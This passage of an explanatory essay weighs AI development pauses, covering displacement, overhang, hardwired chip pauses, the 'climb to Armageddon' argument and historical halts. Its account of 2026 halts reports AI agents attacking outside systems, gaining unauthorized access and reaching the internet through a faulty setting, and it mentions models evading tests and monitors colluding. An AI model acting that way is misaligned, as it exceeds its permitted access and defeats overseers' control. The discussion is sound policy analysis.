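When one developer stops, its rivals can hire its staff, win its customers and reach dangerous capabilities first. If they take less care, the pause has raised the risk. Belrose expected the same to happen between countries if only some of them banned development. Researchers who worried least about safety would move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies. Illegal laboratories would rent chips in countries without a ban, and those countries' governments would see a chance to get ahead. Karnofsky feared that a law full of loopholes would work like an honor system, in which the people most concerned about risk drop out of AI development while the least concerned race ahead.

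ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because a good part of their speed comes from following America. Many people assume instead that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and take the lead, which is the usual worry about a US slowdown. The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who keeps up with far less effort by riding close behind the leader. They train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), adopt methods that others have proved, and buy data cheaply once it is a few months old.

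ChinaTalk puts together an estimate of how much this helps. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it. The result is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. The conclusion depends on which kind of slowdown one has in mind:

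- If American companies build models as fast as before but release each one six months later, Chinese companies lose about six months of material to learn from. The gap may hardly change, and it might even widen.
- If American companies accept limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research, they lose part of their lead. ChinaTalk thinks they would probably keep the rest, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power and China is short of chips.

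These estimates rely on little evidence, as ChinaTalk admits in part, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says that its new defenses may have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90% to 99%. If the defenses hold, Chinese companies should fall further behind, but they would also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. None of this helps an American company that pauses alone, because its nearest rivals are also American.

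The effect of a pause also depends on what the follower does after catching up. Copying a leader that has stopped is easier than going beyond it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself after catching up.

### A rehearsal or a false alarm

A pause also affects whether there will be another one. Companies could learn how to stop a training run, officials could learn how to check that they had, and foreign governments could see that the country takes the danger seriously. For this reason Karnofsky thought that an American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips. He had very low confidence in this view and said he could easily change his mind.

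If nothing terrible happens during a pause, people may also decide that its advocates "cried wolf", end it in a hurry and ignore the next warning. Karnofsky thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel, was patchily enforced and had no effect on chips or methods.

The evidence on whether an early pause would make a later one more likely is mostly analogy. People who debated the question in 2026 drew on the Covid pandemic, when governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, but lockdowns lost support after the first one. They disagreed about whether countries are now better or worse prepared for the next pandemic. A halt to AI training would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown did, so it might provoke less resentment. One participant thought the odds were about 50-50 that an early pause makes a later one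 more likely.

Experience may not settle this, because a pause that prevents a disaster looks much like a pause that nobody needed.

### Who stops, and what makes them stop

How much each path matters depends on who pauses. If only one developer pauses, its staff gain time, but its rivals can overtake it. Overhang is hardly a problem in this case, because those rivals keep using the newest chips and methods. If a whole country pauses, no domestic rival can overtake the developers that stopped, and the time gained depends on the country's lead over other countries.

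A worldwide pause removes most of the danger of displacement, apart from secret projects. It could also last much longer, giving researchers more time but letting more chips and methods accumulate. Belrose opposed even an effective worldwide pause because she thought enforcing it would probably require a form of global government. She put the chance of lasting tyranny in that case at 30% to 40%, and the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. Her critics pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has mostly worked through inspections, without creating a world government.

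Some people who reject an immediate pause would accept a conditional one, which begins only when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself and operating without human help. This would let safety researchers work with stronger models before progress stops. It is also easier to agree on, since someone who thinks the danger is remote loses nothing by promising to stop if it appears. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that companies' own safety policies would build support for such pauses. Amodei now favors similar checkpoints, where a developer must show that its model has certain safety properties before continuing.

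A conditional pause works only if people detect the danger in time. Powerful models may evade tests, and if the warning comes only once the dangerous model exists, there won't be years left to negotiate a treaty. Developers would also need to agree on what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards, but thezvi points out that it doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining, and that companies are hard to compare because their data differ and their models split up text differently. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about relying on capability thresholds and would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

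### Stopping the chips

In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe it in Mint. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved models. Some of the permitted chips would have a particular model's weights built into their circuits. As the new chips replaced the old, the world would lose the ability to train successors to existing AI while keeping its economic benefits.

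The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Secretly training a model well beyond the present frontier would require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and whoever did it would have to convince everyone that they were doing something else. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

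This design addresses both overhang and displacement, because training chips would stop piling up and no country could easily get them elsewhere. Belrose objected that most proposals for a pause left hardware out. That was fair in 2023, but the hardwired pause and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues both cover it. Her claim that stopping hardware is politically much harder than stopping training remains untested.

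The plan has gaps. Governments would need to count all existing training chips. Better training methods would gradually make cheating easier to hide, and the owners of approved models might become monopolists. Some overhang would also remain, because cheap chips for running models would make even approved ones more capable. Belrose noted that existing models perform better when they can try many ideas and check their own work. The professors suggest internationally governed sites where safety researchers could still use training chips for declared, open research.

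### A few months or many years

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a slowdown must last, and so about whether China must take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay, of 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could not.

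He wants the law to require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, welcomed the idea but wanted longer waits. In the group's forecasting model, a 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

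Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI will go through six more generations of models before it reaches a critical level, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days.

The main disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The United States might therefore be able to slow down alone if researchers need six more months, but not if they need five years. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 or 14 months if China couldn't follow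 American work, which is still far short of five years.

Lifland admits that Amodei never quite says a domestic slowdown would be enough. He infers this view from how little Amodei writes about other countries in the essay. Amodei's wider plan includes seeking agreement with China while keeping controls on chip exports, but the risk reduction he promises doesn't seem to depend on such an agreement.

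Lifland thinks the United States should first pause AI research and development, as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They should then go as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

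On 2 December, thezvi asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. His worry about authoritarian states would then no longer apply. He would have to base his case on AI's benefits and on his belief that people can build it safely, and thezvi found no argument for that belief in the essay. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have already gone further than either side with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

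### Adding up the points

An invented example shows how people who agree on all the paths can still disagree about the sign. Suppose catastrophe has a 10% chance if training continues. A pause takes away some percentage points by giving researchers time, and adds some through overhang and through displacement. Three ways of filling in the numbers give these results:

| Assignment | Research time | Overhang | Displacement | Risk with a pause |
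|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | +1 | +1 | 8% |
| B | −3 | +1 | +1 | 9% |
| C | −1 | +2 | +2 | 13% |

A pause lowers the risk when research time subtracts more points than overhang and displacement add. This is true of assignments A and B but not C. A small change in the points could change the result. If research time were worth two points on assignment B instead of three, the pause would have no effect on the risk.

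Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Anthropic can count the security flaws it fixed, Heninger can look for jumps in older technologies, and ChinaTalk can estimate a lead in months, but no one knows how to convert 18,000 repaired flaws or a six-month American lead into a change in the probability of catastrophe. Someone can, without making an obvious mistake, think that safety researchers learn little from today's models and so give a low number for the effect of research time. It is also not an obvious mistake to give a low number for the effect of displacement because rivals seem about as careful as the company that stops.

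Even for someone who accepts assignment C, the design of the pause can determine whether it raises or lowers the risk. If the pause included every country and covered chips, and this eliminated overhang and displacement, the risk would fall to 9%. That person should oppose a pause by one company but might support a worldwide one, unless enforcing it added more than one percentage point of risk.

How much a pause can help also depends on the starting risk, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. If the risk from failed alignment is only 1% or 2%, as Belrose thought, research time can lower it by two points at most, and a little overhang or displacement cancels that benefit. If the starting risk is 50%, research time might lower it by far more than it does under any of the three assignments. The table also omits what people learn from a pause about pausing again, which could matter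 more than all the table's entries if the more dangerous models come later.

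## The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

In all three assignments in that example, research time lowers the risk. People who argue about pauses mostly take this for granted and disagree only about the size of the effect. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, question this assumption. They argue that if AI is going to cause a disaster sooner or later, measures that postpone it make it worse, because AI will be more powerful by then.

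The three philosophers accept that AI is dangerous. They offer the argument as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone believes, and they ask readers to say which premise is false. The journal *Philosophical Studies* published the final version in 2025. The most direct objections to the argument are in comments on an internet forum, though other philosophers have replied to a related paper.

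### The climber and the chalk

Suppose you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip. With it she would climb higher but still fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her. So you shouldn't give her the chalk, even though chalk is a safety device.

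Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure at some point, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the world to be.
3. You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
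4. If you expect an act to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

If the argument is right, people shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument assumes that a failure will certainly happen, though how bad it is can depend on luck. The climber might land on spikes or on pillows, but a higher fall is still worse on average.

The argument doesn't apply to most safety measures outside AI. Sterilizing surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't help burglars become more capable.

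### How likely failure has to be

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system will fail at power 10 without a safety measure and at power 30 with it, and that the harm equals the power. The expected value is −10 without the measure and −30 with it. The measure prevents the failure at power 10, as its makers intended, but leaves the world 20 units worse off.

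Now suppose the measure might prevent failure altogether. Let *q* be the probability that the system still fails, at power 30. The expected value is then −30*q* with the measure and −10 without it, so the measure is better if *q* is below one third. If harm grows with the square of power, the values are −900*q* and −100, and *q* has to be below one ninth.

These sums give no credit for success. If a powerful AI system that never fails is worth +30, the first version becomes

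30(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 30 − 60*q*,

which is better than −10 whenever *q* is below two thirds. On these figures the measure could fail more often than it succeeds and still be worth taking.

A commenter on a forum thread about the paper asked whether it assumes its conclusion. It doesn't quite, because even if failure is certain, that is no reason to withhold safety measures unless later failures are worse. But assuming that failure is certain rules out from the start the main thing safety researchers are trying to achieve, which is preventing it.

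### What optimists have to show

Cappelen and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for safety measures to make disasters rarer, because rarer disasters come later and do more harm. Suppose developers release successive generations of AI, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the harm from the first failure equals the number of the generation that fails. On average, the first failure comes at generation 10. If a safety measure cuts each generation's chance of failing to 1%, the first failure comes on average at generation 100, so the expected harm is ten times as large.

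This result depends on development never stopping. If it stops after 20 generations, the measure cuts the chance of any failure from 88% to 18%, and the expected harm from about 6.4 to about 1.9. In this example, the measure lowers expected harm if development stops within about 50 generations, but raises it if development goes on much longer.

The optimist can also hope that the risk will keep shrinking. If it starts at 10% and halves with every generation, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%, even if development goes on forever. Cappelen and colleagues agree that an optimist needs something like this, with safety improving faster than danger grows. They give three reasons to doubt that it will happen:

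- Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches, and there is a limit to how reliable these can get. They call this bottlenecking.
- Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. They call this the perfection barrier.
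- If AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may grow together, but not perfectly in step. A brief period when harm is ahead could be enough for a disaster, and a later one would be worse. They call this equilibrium fluctuation.

Using many safety techniques at once helps with bottlenecking only if they fail in different circumstances. Three techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same weakness causes all their failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) suggests that a wide range of techniques may share weaknesses. For example, several techniques use some AI systems to monitor others, and the systems might collude.

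However, safety research may also reduce the danger from later, more capable systems. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), danger rises with capability, but safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level. If developers go slower, they know more when they reach each level but spend more months there, so delay helps only if the added knowledge reduces the risk by more than the extra time increases it. The model assumes that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which people dispute.

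Cappelen and Hawthorne have themselves written about AI risk in terms of probabilities. *AI Survival Stories*, which they wrote with Simon Goldstein, covers the ways humanity might survive very powerful AI and the obstacles to each. In a reply to their critics (2025), they say that the obstacles to alignment make success less likely but don't prove that it will fail. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, since a disaster that kills 10,000 people is much easier to be sure of than the end of humanity. But the largest harms contribute most to the sum, and for those the calculation with *q* seems more appropriate than the one that assumes certain failure.

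### Whether an early failure stops the climb

A climber who breaks her ankle stops climbing, at least for a while, but AI developers might keep going after a failure at power 10. The failure at power 30 may then happen anyway, and the world would suffer both.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss this argument using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. They accept that you should obviously save the village, but reply that the AI case is less clear. The later disasters aren't certain, and the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing small disasters could also make AI look safe, attract more money and make the largest disaster happen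 sooner.

The argument depends heavily on how people react to early failures. If people learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, large failures aren't inevitable, which counts against the first premise. But people would then also have a reason not to prevent the small ones, which supports the argument. *AI Survival Stories* describes a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. As a result, nobody is alarmed enough to halt AI research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

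Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that people should be ready to use an accident to win a ban on more powerful AI. They deny that this means causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested in response that unrest over rapid automation was the most likely route to a ban. The three replied that they knew of no good example of such unrest permanently ending automation in a field, and that unrest in one country does little to constrain other countries.

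There are other reasons to doubt that an early failure would stop development. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that quite plausibly none of the several possible warning shots it examines, such as AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure, would produce an adequate response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people see a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it might be a warning of. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with aviation. American regulators investigate every plane crash in depth and keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. The page said in 2025 that AI companies mostly retrained a misbehaving model until the behavior became rare, without finding out exactly what had gone wrong.

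People may also learn without a disaster. According to *Warning shots* (2026), public statements and less harmful events, such as the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, can shift opinion. If so, withholding safety measures to get a useful failure is unnecessary as well as cruel. I think this answers the argument better than claiming that early disasters teach nothing.

Another reply that is about more than the first failure is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that for every large benefit imaginable, such as a cure for cancer, there is a competing harm, such as a new virus. Their answer shows that the balance is uncertain, but not that it is negative.

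### Softer landings and a limit to the harm

You could put a net under the climber instead of trying to prevent the fall. The equivalent for AI is any measure that limits the damage from a failure, and such measures would count against the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt that such measures could cope with the worst failures, because damage is usually harder to undo than to cause, and deaths can't be undone at all.

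They also worry that such measures could change when failures happen. Suppose again that harm grows with the square of power, so a failure at power 20 does 400 units of harm. If a measure makes the timing less predictable, so that the failure comes at power 10 or power 30 with equal probability, the average power at failure is still 20, but the average harm rises to (100 + 900)/2 = 500 units.

That result reverses if harm has a maximum. If nothing can do more than 400 units of harm, the average in the second case is only (100 + 400)/2 = 250. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that, if there is a maximum, their argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. They aren't sure there is a maximum for AI, because a system that could kill everyone might instead keep people alive and torture them.

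For someone mainly worried about extinction, though, the failure can only get so bad. Once a system can kill everybody, extra power can't kill more people, and postponing the failure gives everyone more years of life. So the argument applies only while systems can cause an ordinary disaster but can't yet end humanity. If that period is short, safety measures have little opportunity to make the failure worse.

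### When safety work makes developers bolder

The argument is right that a foreseeable near-term benefit can itself lead to a later harm. Preventing the failure at power 10 is a real benefit, but it also lets the system reach power 30. The managers therefore can't treat the near-term benefit of a safety measure as secure and the long-run effects as noise around it.

This matters more if safety work also speeds up the growth of AI capabilities. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), Trammell discusses a 1975 finding by the economist Sam Peltzman that drivers largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. An AI company might similarly react to better safety techniques by building a more capable system. In one version of Trammell's model, this reaction cancels the whole benefit of safety work if the company's staff think life without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe.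 If they think a catastrophe would be worse, which he expects is more typical, additional safety work can lower the probability of survival. Such a company presumably starts out more cautious, so it has more caution to give up.

Trammell guesses that the effect is weak at present, because safety concerns aren't holding developers back much. One forum commenter on the climbing argument similarly said that people are rushing ahead without any promising way to align AI. If developers will move just as fast without safety measures, providing those measures doesn't speed them up. Trammell expects this could change when companies can build systems that offer enormous benefits along with large risks, because they would then have more reason to hold back until safety improved.

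Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that safety work could do harm, depending on which problems it solves. Company leaders and officials understand some safety problems and will probably delay an AI system until researchers have solved them. Other problems are too obscure for them to notice. Solving the problems they understand brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones, so this work may have low or even negative expected value. Explaining an obscure problem so that leaders understand it is almost as good as solving it.

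Several commenters disagreed. One distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something plainly good because others will respond badly. Another doubted that leaders halt for problems they understand, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai also mentions a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve the obvious problems first to gain the skills for the obscure ones. This was part of Christiano's case for training models on human feedback.

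### Which interventions are like chalk

The climbing argument applies mainly to work that makes it acceptable to deploy a more powerful system, such as training that stops a model from misbehaving in obvious ways or monitoring that catches most of its mistakes. One commenter on the forum thread, who works on alignment methods, conceded that his own methods were vulnerable to the argument.

The argument doesn't apply to interventions that stop AI from becoming more powerful. A worldwide halt or a limit on chips keeps AI from reaching power 30, so the third premise is false in those cases. Another commenter complained that the paper overlooks halting, which is the main safety measure that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now argue for. This limits what the argument covers but doesn't refute it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say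 that its policy implications could include banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware.

Some interventions could make the eventual failure either less harmful or worse. A test for dangerous abilities can block a release, but a pass can also persuade a nervous board to approve one. The managers' six-month halt could also have either effect. If they spend it fixing the faults that would have caused an early failure and then resume training, the failure may come later, when the AI is more powerful and can do more damage. If the halt helps to bring about a lasting limit on how powerful AI can get, it would limit that damage. When the managers announce the halt, they may not know which effect it will have.

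## What past interventions and forecasts show

The managers can't test their halt in advance, but they can check how well people predicted the effects of earlier interventions. Five cases are especially relevant: a moratorium in genetics, a funding pause in virology, an open letter about AI, a way of training AI models, and AI companies' promises to stop. For each, it helps to ask what people predicted, what happened, and how much of it the intervention caused. The last question is usually the hardest because nobody saw what would have happened without the intervention.

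These cases are famous, so they aren't a fair sample. Historians rarely write about interventions that changed nothing.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. John Morrow and his colleagues put frog genes into bacteria. Their experiment increased fears that genes for cancer or drug resistance could cross between species and escape from a laboratory, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

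In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought together a small group of scientists at MIT. In an open letter published that July, they asked colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This was the first voluntary moratorium in science. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and others, and agreed on guidelines that let the research resume.

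Berg's group counted on colleagues to stop the experiments without a law and on a conference to produce workable rules, and both happened within seven months. The group claimed only that the experiments might be dangerous. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and American authorities relaxed their rules within a few years, as many biologists came to think the early fears had been exaggerated.

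The moratorium clearly delayed the experiments and probably led to more careful containment. Whether it prevented a disaster is much harder to establish, because the experiments may have been safe all along.

Asilomar's later effects are also hard to judge. Gene cloning became the basis of a large industry. Asilomar may have helped that industry by persuading the public that scientists could govern themselves, or the industry may have grown just as fast without it. The conference also became a model for meetings in other fields that Berg's group could hardly have planned for. *Asilomar Case Summary* notes the parallel with a geoengineering meeting held at Asilomar in 2010, and AI researchers met there in 2017.

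The geneticists had an easier task than AI developers would have. Their field was small and relied heavily on public money, and no company lost its lead because of the seven-month delay.

### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus abilities it doesn't have in nature. The best-known examples are two studies from 2011, in which a variant of bird flu gained the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, as Discover recounts.

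In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that would make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, cited recent safety incidents at government laboratories in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The federal health department, HHS, said the pause would allow a full assessment of risks and benefits, with the goal of developing a new policy.

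The pause on gain-of-function research cut off funding for 21 studies and lasted three years. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for funding decisions, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). From then on, a department panel had to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments before the government funded them.

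The government got the review and the policy it had promised, although it could have carried out the review without pausing the research. It is less clear whether the policy made anyone safer. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the framework, but some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. Burki found scientists still split over the benefits and risks of the research. According to Reason (2025), critics have long argued that neither the pause nor the later rules restricted the most dangerous experiments. The government issued another framework in 2024 to clarify which experiments needed review.

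The pause also covered only federal money, so it didn't stop work that private donors or other governments paid for.

Nobody can tell from what happened during the pause how it affected pandemic risk. If this research had a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic (an invented figure), three years would pass without one 97% of the time even if the pause did nothing, and 100% of the time if it removed the danger. Three years without one are almost no evidence either way. People also still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, so they don't agree on whether this kind of accident has already happened.

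### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, companies would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if companies refused to stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

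No major developer announced a six-month pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, within a few months. Critics who had predicted that companies would ignore the request to pause were right. But because nobody paused, the case provides no evidence on whether a pause would have helped.

The letter may still have had indirect effects. AI risk became a normal subject for politicians that year, and governments held their first summit on AI safety in November. However, OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the letter and GPT-4 eight days before it, and those products might have started the same debate without the letter. The letter may also have done harm by making later warnings easier to dismiss when the six months passed without a disaster.

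In her Associated Press story on Anthropic's delay, Barbara Ortutay writes that watchdogs had been urging the industry to slow down for years, but that the pressure mounted in 2026 after models appeared to evade human instructions. This is a little evidence that the incidents did more than the letter to slow companies down, though the letter might still have affected how people interpreted those incidents.

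### Training on human feedback

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published a method for teaching an AI system goals that nobody could write down precisely. People compare pairs of the system's attempts and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce attempts that this model rates highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although a good backflip would have been hard to define in code.

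The researchers were partly motivated by safety, because a powerful system given a slightly wrong goal may do something dangerous in pursuing it. They expected human feedback to bring systems closer to what people want, and in an important sense it did. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

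The method also made language models much easier to sell. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI and pushed other companies to release their own chatbots. If faster competition raises the risk of catastrophe, this side effect could outweigh the method's direct safety benefit.

Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that companies could have made nearly as good products by training models to imitate human answers, and that they would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more useful. He also thought that avoiding it would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then caught up suddenly. His critics think the research brought the boom forward enough to matter.

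Both sides agree on what happened. Their dispute is hard to settle because it is about when ChatGPT or something like it would have appeared without the research, and whether an earlier boom was bad. An earlier boom left less time to prepare, but it gave safety researchers useful models to study sooner and alerted the public while those models were still fairly weak.

### Companies' promises to stop

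Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. Supporters hoped that Anthropic would keep this commitment under pressure and that other companies would make similar ones.

Anthropic removed the promise to pause dangerous AI development from its safety policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy no longer explicitly mentions pausing, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Instead, the company promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling risks. A careful reader could have foreseen the change, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones.

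Yet within months both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed each kind of work to resume once it judged that work safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

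When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Many other projects were waiting for stronger security, and safety and alignment research was to resume first.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It stopped outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest had not.

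In September an OpenAI research model exploited a faulty setting and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would therefore have started on 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training when it resumed.

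In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Unlike the earlier halts, this delay wasn't a response to a particular incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Training is due to begin in January, but the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

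These events count against the simplest predictions on both sides. Companies stopped without a law forcing them to, though many sceptics had thought competition would prevent this. But Anthropic stopped after it had dropped its promise, so the promise can't have been necessary.

The original idea was also that tests would reveal a dangerous ability before it caused trouble, and that the company would then pause. This partly describes OpenAI, which attributed its August halt to both the July incident and early evidence that its next model might cross a danger threshold. Its executives told Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the incident. Anthropic's tests failed to give a warning, and the company later admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did.

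The halts led to repairs. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company then fixed. It might have found the same weaknesses without stopping, but it would have been training on faulty systems while it looked. Another model got onto the internet within weeks of the end of the August pause, which shows that a short halt can guarantee little.

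It's too early to say whether the halts changed the industry's behavior. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but endorsing a rival's call is a much smaller commitment than matching its delay.

### Forecasting politics 25 years ahead

The conclusions drawn from these cases depend heavily on how one reads the history. Forecasting studies are more systematic, because researchers record people's predictions in advance and score them later, but few cover long periods. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, reviewed the subject and found that old forecasts are often too vague to check and that the data needed to check them may no longer exist.

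The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through war, negotiation or secession. After the 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

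They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

For comparison, they also scored a simple rule that gave every country or border the actual frequency of change, known as the base rate. Over 25 years this was 12% for nuclear weapons and 23% for borders. The rule had an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known these frequencies beforehand. The average scores were:

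| Question and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
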